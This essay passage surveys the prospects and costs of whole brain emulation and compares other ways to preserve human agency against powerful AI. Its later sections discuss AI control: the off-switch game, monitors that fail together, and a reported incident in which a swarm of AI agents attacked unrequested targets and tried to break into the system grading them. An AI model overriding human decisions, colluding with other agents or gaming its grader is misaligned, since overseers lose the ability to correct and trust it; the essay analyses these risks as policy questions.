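*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) divides whole brain emulation into three tasks: mapping a brain's structure, recording what its nerve cells do, and building a computer model that uses both kinds of data to work as the brain does. The report estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on this goal.

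An emulation differs from a simulation that merely produces similar results. A language model trained on a woman's diary might imitate her style well, but if asked about a childhood event she never wrote about, it would probably invent a memory. An emulation of her brain would remember as much of the event as she does.

To map a brain, technicians preserve it chemically after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every nerve cell through the slices, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the nerve cells and the connections between them. Scientists published the first in 1986, for a worm with about 300 nerve cells. In October 2024 an international consortium completed one for an adult fruit fly, with 139,255 nerve cells and about 50 million connections. According to UKRI's *First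 map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*, the corrections alone took an estimated 33 person-years.

Mammal brains are much harder to map. In 1979 the biologist Francis Crick gave the wiring and activity of a cubic millimetre of brain as an example of something it was no use asking for. The New York Times (2025) reported that more than 100 scientists had achieved this in a mouse. Their map includes about 120,000 nerve cells and 523 million connections, but it covers only 0.2 per cent of the mouse's brain. People have checked a small fraction of the cells. The largest comparable map of human tissue covers less than a millionth of the brain, and people have fully checked 104 of that map's roughly 16,000 cells.

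Recording brain activity is further behind, because it requires a living brain. Scientists can make active nerve cells glow and follow about a million of them at once in a mouse, roughly 1 per cent of its brain, but this method is too slow to catch every impulse. Electrodes catch each impulse, but from a few thousand cells at most. Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's nerve cells at once, and even in the worm the most anyone has recorded is about half.

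In *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay for Asimov Press, Schons calculates that a full recording of a human brain would need 17.2 trillion measurements a second, or 200 for each of 86 billion nerve cells. The best current method makes about 20 million a second, so it would have to improve 860,000-fold. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to rule out full recordings of mammalian brains for the foreseeable future. Researchers would instead have to infer a cell's behavior from its structure.

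Computing power is less of an obstacle. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simplified nerve cells, about as many as in a human brain, on 14,000 graphics processors, the chips that also run most AI systems. The simulation ran at 1/120 of normal speed. However, the researchers lacked the data to reproduce any particular person's brain. They had to guess most of the wiring from a coarse medical scan, and they gave each cell only a fifth to a tenth as many connections as a real one has.

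### From a mouse to a human

In 2023 Wellcome, a British medical research charity, assessed what it would take to map a whole mouse brain. By Schons's account of the assessment, 20 microscopes would need about five years and $200–300 million to take the pictures. Correcting the software's mistakes, known as proofreading, would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project might take 17 years. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that the proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years, some 3,000 times the work the fly needed. A mouse has only 500 times as many nerve cells, but each takes more work because mouse cells are larger and have more branches.

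Schons now thinks three advances have made it possible to map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. Laboratories can swell brain tissue to twenty times its normal size, so that ordinary light microscopes can show the connections. E11 Bio (2024), a research organisation, is developing protein labels that give each cell its own colour. It estimates that proofreading accounts for more than 95 per cent of the cost, and Google's PATHFINDER software reduces human proofreading about eightyfold.

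The last advance alone would not bring the cost down to $100 million. An eightyfold reduction would cut Wellcome's proofreading estimate to roughly $90–260 million, and the total with imaging would still be about $290–560 million. Reaching $100 million would also require much cheaper imaging. Later in the same essay, Schons estimates that the first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and later ones in the tens of millions, which seems easier to defend.

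A human has about 86 billion nerve cells, roughly 1,200 times the 70 million or so in a mouse. Imaging costs depend more on volume, and *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) puts the human brain at about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's. The table scales proofreading by the number of cells and imaging by volume, and uses both ratios for Schons's total.

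| | Mouse | Human, at the same prices |
|---|---|---|
| Work for one microscope | 100 years | 240,000 years |
| Imaging, from the 2023 estimate | $200–300 million | $480–720 billion |
| Proofreading, from the 2023 estimate | $7–21 billion | $9–26 trillion |
| Everything, from Schons's lowest estimate | $100 million | $120–240 billion |

The cost of mapping a brain will probably fall. The worm's connectome cost about $16,500 per nerve cell, and recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per nerve cell. To map a human brain for a billion dollars, the cost would have to fall to about one cent per cell. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 forum post whose author made many of the estimates with the AI model Claude, suggests that 16,000 microscopes could scan a human brain in a year for about $4 billion. But this assumes that engineers can combine the best current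 way of preparing tissue with much faster microscopes, which nobody has yet done at the necessary resolution.

### Why a connectome is not a working mind

Scientists have had the worm's connectome for forty years, yet their best models reproduce only a few of its simple behaviours, such as crawling in a zigzag. One reason is that an electron microscope shows where two nerve cells meet but reveals little about the molecules that determine how strongly one affects the other. Cells also influence one another through chemicals that spread outside the mapped connections. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment that measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of worm nerve cells. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring.

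Learning is harder still to reproduce. Most current models keep the strength of every connection fixed. According to the forum post, an emulation like this might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form new memories. To model learning, researchers need to know how connections change over hours and days. However, the methods that show connections in enough detail destroy the tissue, so researchers can image each brain only once.

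Small errors in an upload's learning rules could matter a great deal. Antidepressants, stress and lack of sleep alter mood and memory. An upload with slightly wrong rules might be like someone on a powerful drug she never agreed to take and cannot stop taking.

An upload who could not learn anything would also lack much of what Bratman considers distinctive of human agency, even if her connectome were perfect. She might weigh two options sensibly, but she could not remember in the afternoon why she had begun a project that morning, and so could be unable to govern her own life.

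### The fruit fly that nobody uploaded

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean itself and ate. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the fly works. When its leg touches virtual sugar or dust lands on its antennae, the program activates the corresponding sensory cells in a simplified model of about 140,000 nerve cells. The model runs for 15 milliseconds, and the program then reads a few of the modeled cells that, in a real fly, carry commands from the brain to the body. It translates their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom". A separate model of the body, which can already make these movements, carries them out. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the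 cycle repeats.

Eon acknowledges that its model has almost no learning, hunger or hormones, and that its makers chose some of the links between brain and body by hand. It also acknowledges that the visual system activity shown prominently in the video hardly affects what the fly does.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* objects that a script with three rules (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could replace the simulated brain and produce much the same video. Eon could partly answer this objection by scrambling the connections in its model and showing that the simulated fly then performed the wrong behaviours. That would be evidence that the wiring selects what the fly does, but not that it controls the legs. In a real fly, about 15,000 nerve cells in the equivalent of a spinal cord turn commands into leg movements, and Eon simulated none of them.

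Better evidence supports the brain model that Eon borrowed. Its creators showed in 2024 that simulated sugar activated roughly the same cells in the model as real sugar does in a living fly. But Schons notes that they had to silence most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering.

Some of the company's advisers objected to the announcement. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, who had advised Eon not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Robin Hanson, another adviser, reposted his comment. Andregg has replied that uploading comes in levels. His critics answer that, by that standard, every earlier model that used real wiring data was also a partial upload. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, has called for agreed definitions and tests.

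### Forecasts for emulation and for AI

Some earlier predictions of brain emulation were too optimistic. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* reports that the neuroscientist Henry Markram promised in 2009 to simulate a human brain within ten years. An IBM researcher claimed in 2007 to have simulated a mouse brain, and in 2009 announced a simulation of a cat brain. Yet nobody had a connectome of either animal, and nobody has one now. More recently, Eon has said it wants to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*.

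Schons is more cautious. He thinks that with enough funding, researchers could emulate an animal such as a fruit fly in three to eight years. If that succeeds, his optimistic estimate is a mouse emulation in the 2030s for about a billion dollars and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. But he says the human emulation could arrive 20 to 50 years later, and the costs could be ten times higher. His figure for the human emulation is lower than the cost of a human connectome at current prices, so he must expect prices to fall a long way.

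Forecasts for AI usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Some heads of leading AI laboratories expect AGI within one to four years. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047.

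| Forecast | What would arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Markram, 2009 | A simulated human brain | By 2019 |
| Schons, optimistic | A human emulation | Late 2040s |
| Schons, with his longest delay | A human emulation | Late 2090s |
| Fast AI forecast, from some laboratory heads | AGI | 2027–2030 |
| Slow AI forecast, from the survey median | Machines better than people at every task | 2047 |

If the laboratory heads are right, AGI will arrive more than fifteen years before even Schons's optimistic date for emulation. Emulation and AI might arrive at about the same time if the survey is right, but only if emulation avoids all the delays Schons considers possible. None of these dates is reliable. The survey's median moved 13 years earlier in one year, and Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters have had no chance to check their methods against results.

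AGI would also not automatically bring AI dominance. People might keep control of it for decades, which would give researchers more time to develop uploading. More money might help too. The forum post estimates that emulation receives perhaps tens of millions of dollars a year, while AI receives hundreds of billions. But emulation is such a small field that it would need years to hire and train enough people to spend a large sum well.

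### If uploading came first

If governments halted AI development in 2030 and researchers emulated a human brain in 2050, the emulation might still not be an upload of anybody. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. Engineers would need further advances to reproduce a particular person's memories and character, and whether the result was really that person would be a separate question.

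The first uploads would also be much slower than Chalmers and Buterin had in mind. The forum post estimates that an upload would need 10,000 to 40,000 of the advanced AI chips of the early 2020s, cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run, and think at most about five times as fast as a biological human. A realistic model has to advance in steps of about a tenth of a millisecond, and every chip must exchange results with the others before the next step. At ten times normal speed, each step would have to finish in about a hundredth of a millisecond, less time than the chips need for the calculations alone. Faster or specialised chips could raise this limit, but a thousandfold speed-up would require a very different machine.

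Few people could be uploaded at first. According to the post's forecast, the world will have computing power equal to about 100 million of these chips by the end of 2027. At 20,000 chips per upload, that could run 5,000 uploads if the chips were used for nothing else. Uploading would preserve the uploads' own agency long before anyone else's, and billions of biological humans would have to trust those few thousand uploads to represent them.

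Early uploads would therefore need a long period without superior AI, during which engineers could make them cheaper, faster and more personal. As with the ban that Wiblin discussed, people who could enforce such a halt to AI development would already have the final say.

### If AI came first

AI that people still controlled might bring uploading much sooner. It could trace nerve cells, correct the resulting maps and design experiments, but it could not eliminate the laboratory work. According to the forum post, nerve cells grown for experiments need one to three months to mature. Researchers would then have to scan and emulate at least one mouse before they risked destroying a human brain. The mouse might take two to four months, and the human scan another two to four. The author thinks all this would take about six months if everything worked the first time, and more realistically over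 a year.

This may be the fastest route to uploading, but people would have to keep control of the AI during that year without help from uploads. If they managed it, uploading could strengthen their position afterwards. A year might also be too short for the most important test, since nobody can confirm in a few weeks that an upload will remain sane and recognisable for decades.

If an AI were already dominant, people could be uploaded only with its permission. A benevolent AI might offer uploading to anyone who wanted it, as a ruler might offer his subjects an excellent education. People who accepted would gain abilities, but they would not be any more secure.

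### Preserving brains until uploading is possible

People who expect to die before uploading is possible could have their brains preserved. Technicians have to preserve a brain to map it anyway, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that they can then take as long as they like to scan it. Waiting could also help because scanning destroys the brain, so a team that overlooked an important molecule could not go back for it. A preserved brain could stay in storage until researchers knew what to look for.

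The American company Nectome was founded to offer aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation. Technicians pump a fixative through the blood vessels, which locks the brain's proteins in place. They then add a kind of antifreeze and cool the brain to about −135 °C, so that it solidifies without forming ice crystals. In 2018 Hayworth's foundation awarded a prize for a pig brain preserved this way, after electron microscope images showed that its connections were intact. The fixative makes it practically impossible to revive the brain, so the patient is relying on uploading or some equally distant technology.

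Technicians must start very soon after the heart stops, before blood vessels become blocked, so that the fixative can reach the whole brain. The method would probably work best for terminally ill people whose doctors can legally help them die at a planned time, so it depends on doctors' cooperation. Doctors have good reason to hesitate, because they could not tell a patient how likely she is to benefit, and a patient who overestimates her chances might choose to die earlier.

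MIT ended a research collaboration with Nectome in 2018, saying that neuroscientists did not yet know whether any method could preserve all the kinds of molecules involved in memory and the mind. Images of intact connections do not answer this objection, because a connectome alone is not enough to produce a working mind. Nobody can record activity in a preserved brain either, so researchers would have to learn to infer that activity from the brain's structure.

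Even perfect preservation would not make anyone secure, because a preserved person depends on strangers to keep her cold for perhaps a century. She can leave money and instructions, but she cannot enforce the instructions. If AI becomes dominant during that time, it will decide whether she wakes and in what kind of world. Preservation might keep her from dying before uploading is possible, but it would not help her if uploading came too late to prevent AI dominance.

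### Whether to hurry

If emulation is likely to arrive too late, one response is to speed it up. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses a proposal to upload AI safety researchers and run them faster, so that safety research can keep pace with AI. Supporters hope an upload would be easier to trust than an AI built from scratch, because it would start with a human's motives.

The estimates in the forum post count heavily against this plan. Even if an uploaded researcher ran at five times human speed, each hour of her work would cost about $8,000, enough to hire 40 human experts at $200 an hour. She would be worth the cost only if she could do something they could not. It would also be hard to verify that she was trustworthy if a small error in the emulation could change her personality.

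Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg gave another reason to hurry in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013). If people learned to emulate brains while computers could barely run one, the number and speed of uploads would increase slowly, giving society time to adjust. If they learned how only after powerful computers had become cheap, millions of fast uploads might appear almost at once. This argument is weaker now, because companies have since built enormous computing centres for AI. Eckersley and Sandberg also thought that much depended on computer security, because thieves who could steal computing power could run stolen minds on it.

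*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that hurrying the research would backfire. Researchers will learn to reproduce parts of the brain before they can emulate all of it, and AI developers can use those parts immediately. Suppose a laboratory discovers how people learn a new concept from two or three examples. An AI company could use the finding within months, while the laboratory would still need a complete scan, a model of every other process and a way to test the result. The essay concludes that solving the whole problem would be very good, but that solving between 5 and 95 per cent of it would be bad, and that a partial solution is more likely.

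It adds that researchers who cannot find out how some part of the brain works will be tempted to use machine learning to train a substitute until the emulation performs well. The result might be more capable but less human, and would lose the advantage that made people trust an emulation.

The essay allows for two exceptions. Mapping the brain's connections may do little harm if nobody uses the maps to work out how the brain learns. Emulation research would also add little danger if AI companies had already discovered the brain's most useful methods themselves. The second exception may be becoming more important, because AI has advanced very quickly with little help from detailed brain research.

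Nick Bostrom had warned of the same danger in *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought work on emulation might instead lead to AI that borrowed some of the brain's methods without its motives, and that such a system might be less safe than either an emulation or an AI designed from first principles. He also pointed out that even if uploads came first, somebody might still build a superintelligent AI later, and humanity would then have to survive two dangerous transitions instead of one.

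Whether it would be better for uploads to come first depends partly on how risky their own arrival would be, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that the chance of disaster is 20 per cent if AI comes first. Suppose also that uploads, if they came first, could reduce the later danger from AI to 12 per cent, but that their arrival would carry a 10 per cent risk of its own. The chance of surviving both would then be 0.90 × 0.88, or about 79 per cent, slightly worse than the 80 per cent chance without uploads. If the arrival of uploads carried only a 5 per cent risk, the chance would rise to about 84 per cent, and it would be better for uploads to come first.

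The forum post estimates that an extra $100 million from donors for emulation before AGI might bring AGI forward by about a day and shorten the wait for emulation after AGI by about a week. These figures suggest that both the hopes and the fears are exaggerated, at least for spending on this scale. But they are guesses about an average project, and a single discovery about how brains learn could have a far larger effect.

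According to the post, the case for investing in emulation research is strongest if governments have halted AI development but might not be able to maintain the halt. Each month saved in developing uploads would then make it more likely that they arrived before the halt collapsed. The author sees only about a 1 per cent chance of a future in which such a halt exists and uploads would be useful for safety. Governments would also have to stop AI developers from using the emulation researchers' discoveries, which might otherwise help to end the halt.

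## Ways to preserve human agency without uploading

Uploading will probably arrive too late to prevent AI dominance, so people who want to remain agents need other options. One test of an option is whether it would still work if a powerful AI opposed it. An option that needs the AI's consent might leave people considerable freedom, but it could not make them secure, because the AI could withdraw it.

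### Not building superintelligence, or building it more slowly

People can avoid becoming the pets of a superintelligence by not building one. Sparrow thinks a concern for freedom gives people a strong reason to halt research that might lead to a superintelligence. He would expect anyone who took the danger seriously to want such research treated like work on chemical or biological weapons, which international law prohibits. Most people who worry about the danger try to make the AI friendly instead, and many of them assume that any technology that is possible will be invented.

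The weapons comparison is partly encouraging because more than 190 countries have joined the treaty that bans chemical weapons. But nerve gas has no medical benefit, so a country loses little by giving it up. A country that gave up superintelligence might also give up new medicines, and might fear that a rival would build it anyway.

In October 2025, a group including Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon called for a ban on AI superintelligence (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done "safely and controllably". The statement later had 71,390 signatures. Stuart Russell, a signatory who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, said that this is not a ban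 "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). For human agency, the most important condition is control, because a benevolent AI might be safe even if nobody could overrule it.

The institute also commissioned a poll, in which 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 per cent "don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure seems to come from the finding that only 5 per cent supported unregulated development, but someone can favour regulation and still want their own country to build superintelligence first.

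In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing AI progress deliberately, since no company or country wants to slow down alone, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and said that companies must slow down. He noted that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. In 2023, Amodei had seen little point in slowing down because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

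*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists the obstacles to acting on this agreement: competition at home and abroad, the companies' desire for profit, and opposition from President Trump.

The companies have since taken some steps on their own. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help develop better ones.

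In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed that the law require more, including risk assessments, independent tests and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. The limit might be a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. If a company produced a new model every four months and could do nothing useful while it waited, a 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by about 12 per cent, and a 90-day wait by 75 per cent.

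Amodei still calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, does not want to lose its benefits, and believes that companies can build it safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei does not explain this last belief or say whether he would want a pause that every country joined. Thezvi adds that companies have not given outside evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. This weakens the approach, since companies will hesitate to slow down if nobody can check that their rivals are slowing down too.

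A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The disempowerment criterion is more relevant to human agency, because a system could exceed human cognitive ability and still leave people the final say. But to apply it, regulators would have to judge what a system could do before it did it. The bill also calls for agreements to stop other countries from building superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The bill never left committee, and TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*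 reports that Sanders intends to revive it in January 2027.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes a limit on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. The limit could rise as safety methods improve or as people become more capable. The paper argues that even a perfectly aligned AI might be "beyond our control" if it were far beyond our understanding. OpenAI has thus accepted much of Sparrow's point that good motives do not limit an AI's power.

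OpenAI would measure intelligence mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. But language models already predict the next word better than people do, so human performance on this test cannot serve as the limit. A model can also become more dangerous without its perplexity changing, for example if someone gives it better tools. OpenAI would use other tests as well.

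If people avoided building superintelligence, they would keep all four aspects of agency to the extent they have them now. This approach doesn't require any AI's consent. Its weakest point is that nearly every country and company able to build superintelligence would have to comply. Weaker AI systems could still replace workers and make decisions for people who found that convenient.

### AI that accepts correction

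In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argues that engineers should stop giving AI systems fixed objectives. He proposes machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do. Such a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off, because their wish to do so would be evidence that it was wrong about their preferences.

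Russell and three colleagues worked out this idea mathematically in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). To take a simplified example, an AI that manages a city's water is considering a new treatment, which would bring either a benefit of 10 or a harm of 10. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that the treatment would be beneficial. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it first asks people who always judge correctly, they will approve the treatment only when it is beneficial, which raises the expected value to 0.6 × 10 = 6.

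If people misjudge one proposal in five, however, asking is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 4, still better than the 2 from going ahead without asking. But if the AI is 95 per cent sure that the treatment is beneficial, going ahead is worth 9 and asking only 7.5. In this example the AI has a reason to ask only while people are less likely to be wrong than it is, and a superintelligence would usually be wrong less often than people.

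Russell could reply that the AI is uncertain about what people want, and that people know what they want better than any machine does. That may be true of a woman deciding whether to move nearer to her mother, but an AI that had watched her for decades might predict her choice, and how happy it would make her, better than she could. It might then satisfy her preferences by ignoring her decision. Serving people's preferences is therefore different from obeying their decisions, and their decisions have an effect only if the AI obeys them.

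Engineers could try to build an AI that accepts correction regardless of its own conclusions. If this worked well, people could use a very capable AI as a government uses a civil service, and keep the final say. But nobody has shown how to make this reliable in a system much more capable than its overseers, as Rost found when he considered how institutions might govern one. People also have to notice a mistake before they can correct it, and OpenAI reports that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

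Under this approach, people's decisions still change what the AI does. That influence is secure only if the AI cannot refuse, and people may not find out whether it can until they attempt a correction that conflicts with its goals.

### Personal AI representatives

People could also have AI systems act for them. In 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo proposed giving each citizen a software agent that would learn their views and vote on legislation for them. Citizens could then decide on laws directly without reading them all. Such an agent might also bargain with companies, like the AI delegate in an earlier example that negotiated a tenant's rent.

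At its best, this would give ordinary people the kind of help that only the rich can now afford. A nurse who works nights cannot attend hearings about a new road, but her representative could read every document, object to the route past her daughter's school, and ask her when it was unsure, so her wishes would have more effect than they do today.

Small errors could matter a great deal if many people used similar representatives. Suppose that 51 per cent of voters oppose a bill and everyone's representative runs on the same AI model. If the model mistakes 3 per cent of the opponents for supporters, only about 49.5 per cent of votes will go against the bill, and it will pass. Each misrepresented voter would see one mistake in her own record and might dismiss it. Whoever controlled the model could produce such mistakes deliberately.

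Citizens could reduce this danger by using models from different developers and checking a sample of the votes cast on their behalf, but checking uses up time they hoped to save. A voter still exercises her agency if she gives instructions and reviews the results. If she instead lets her representative guess what she wants for thirty years, she may no longer have political views.

A representative also needs someone to enforce the agreements it negotiates. A tenant's lawyer is useful because a court can make the landlord keep his agreement. A dominant AI could negotiate with eight billion representatives and then ignore the agreements, so this method would protect people's effect on outcomes only with the AI's consent.

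### Areas reserved for human decision

People might keep some decisions for themselves and leave the rest to AI. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions that a machine makes alone. On a larger scale, people might set aside a territory where they govern themselves without advanced AI, a form of the isolation that Chalmers considered.

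Such a territory can preserve people's control over their daily lives, but not over outside decisions that affect them. The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Indian Ocean, live by hunting and fishing and attack most outsiders who land. Their own decisions shape nearly everything in their daily lives. But they are left alone because India forbids anyone to approach the island, and they have no say in that policy or in the emissions that raise the sea around them.

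A reserve therefore does well at protecting people's capacity to make decisions and their exercise of that capacity, but it protects the effect of their decisions only within its borders. Its greatest value might be that people there would keep up the skills of governing. If the rest of humanity had delegated everything to AI and wanted to stop, it would need people who still knew how to run a hospital or settle a dispute.

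The weakest point of a reserve is the division of authority between it and the world outside. Somebody has to decide which side handles a new disease, a water shortage or a child who wants to leave. If the AI decides, people have only as much authority inside the reserve as it allows. If people decide and can enforce their decision, they have the final say over the AI, at least on that question.

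Decisions reserved for humans can also become formalities. A president might have ten minutes to respond to a warning of a nuclear attack, and an AI might have selected all the evidence she sees. She could reject the AI's recommendation but would have little basis for a different decision.

### Brain-computer interfaces and biological enhancement

Existing brain-computer interfaces mostly restore abilities that people have lost. In 2024 a paralysed man with a Neuralink implant used his thoughts to move a cursor and play chess. A Stanford team reported in 2023 that an implant let a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly produce 62 words a minute, compared with roughly 160 in ordinary conversation. With a large vocabulary, the computer got about one word in four wrong. In 2024 researchers at the University of California, Davis reported about 97 per cent accuracy with another patient.

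These devices have greatly increased their users' agency. A man who can tell his family what he wants has gained more from his implant than most people could gain from any enhancement. But the devices don't make anyone think faster than a healthy person, so they don't show that an interface could help people keep up with AI.

A faster connection might not help much either. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) that people think and act at only about ten bits a second, whether they are typing, playing a video game or solving a Rubik's cube. If they are right, a fast typist is already near the limit, and the bottleneck is the brain itself, not the connection Musk hopes to improve. The estimate measures what people do in particular tasks, so it might miss some background thinking.

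Adding brain tissue is a more radical idea. Brain organoids are pieces of brain-like tissue, usually a few millimetres across, that scientists grow from stem cells. In *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, Kitamura (2025) uses a theoretical model, without experiments, to compare futures in which people connect their brains to machines, to large organoids, or to both.

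In the model, a machine can add unlimited processing power, but only the user's own brain tissue can give genuine consent. The machine can prepare decisions, but they must pass through the user's brain, which has limited capacity. Past a certain point, adding machine power therefore produces decisions that the user has not really made. Organoids avoid this limit because Kitamura counts them as part of the user's brain, but under the model's assumptions, larger organoids pose a greater risk to the user's identity. Combining organoids with a machine reduces the amount of new tissue needed for the same total power.

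Kitamura concludes that the combination balances the two risks. But in this model AI improves exponentially, so the new tissue has to keep growing too. If a person can direct a system with ten times the power of her own tissue, then to match an AI a thousand times as powerful as a natural brain, she would need organoids with 99 times her brain's capacity. Without a machine she would need 999 times, but even with 99 it is hard to see why the resulting mind would still be hers. When the AI doubled its power again, she would have to double her tissue. Kitamura also doesn't consider how quickly anyone could develop these technologies, and acknowledges that connecting organoids and machines to a human brain still requires further research.

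Genetic selection is closer to practical use, but its effects are small and slow. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that parents who chose the embryo with the highest genetic score for intelligence would gain about 2.5 IQ points on average. A child born in 2027 would not finish school until the 2040s.

At best, enhancement could help people better judge the AI systems they oversee. This would protect capacity, and people could begin without any AI's consent. Enhancement alone would not give their decisions more effect, and an implant that can write signals to the brain might make people less secure, since whoever controlled it could interfere with their thoughts.

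### Several AIs that check one another

If no single AI could defeat all the others, each might prevent the rest from seizing power. OpenAI makes a similar argument about companies, saying that competition between them helps prevent a concentration of power. AI systems could also monitor one another on people's behalf. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. They hoped the judge could recognise a flaw that one AI pointed out, even if she could not have found it alone.

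At its best, this would let people control systems more capable than themselves, but it depends on the AIs making different mistakes. Suppose three monitors each miss one dangerous action in ten. If they fail independently, all three will miss only one in a thousand. If shared training makes them all miss the same one in twenty, a fourth monitor with that training would hardly help.

The AIs might also cooperate against people. Amodei describes the OpenAI agents in the 2026 attack as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to break into the system that graded their work. He fears that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. The incident shows that having many agents does not guarantee that they will restrain one another. It is weaker evidence about rival companies' AIs, because all these agents came from one developer.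 But rivals might also cooperate if they had more to gain from people than from each other.

Rivalry between powerful actors does not necessarily protect weaker ones. In the eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria were wary of one another, and they kept the balance of power by dividing Poland until none was left. AI systems could similarly agree to divide the world's resources among themselves.

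Whether several AIs would keep people secure depends on who settles disagreements between the AIs. People keep the final say if they can listen to both sides and enforce a decision. If the AIs can settle matters among themselves, people need the consent of at least some of them, though losing one AI's goodwill would be less disastrous than losing the goodwill of a single ruling AI.

### Whether preserving agency depends on uploading

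| Method | What it could protect | Whether it works only if AI consents |
|---|---|---|
| Not building superintelligence, or building it more slowly | All four aspects, as far as people have them now | No, but nearly everyone who could build it must comply |
| AI that accepts correction | Effect, and security if the AI cannot refuse | Yes, if the AI is able to refuse |
| Personal AI representatives | Effect, and exercise if people stay involved | Yes, unless people can enforce agreements |
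| Areas reserved for human decision | Capacity and exercise, with effect inside the area | Yes, unless people can defend the border |
| Brain-computer interfaces and biological enhancement | Capacity | No, unless an AI is already dominant |
| Several AIs that check one another | Effect and security, if people settle disagreements | Yes, unless people can enforce their decisions |
| Uploading | Capacity, if the person survives | Yes, if an AI is dominant or controls the hardware |

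People can preserve their agency without uploading, which matters much less than preventing an unchecked power from arising. If people can enforce rules against a stronger AI, they don't need to match its abilities, but even a fast-thinking upload has no security if a dominant AI owns the hardware she runs on.

Uploading might be a useful addition to the other methods, but it could not replace them. A supporter of uploading could reply that biological humans might prevent an unchecked power for twenty years but not for a thousand, and that uploads would be better at preventing one. That is possible, but biological humans would still have to prevent one on their own until uploading was ready, and then keep the uploads in check too.

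Preventing an unchecked power would also not be enough if people stopped making decisions or institutions stopped needing people. The methods could support one another. A slower pace would give engineers time to test whether AI systems accept correction, and areas reserved for human decisions would give the people who oversee those systems practice in deciding without AI. Most of these methods have to be put in place while people can still enforce their decisions, because afterwards only the AI could allow them.

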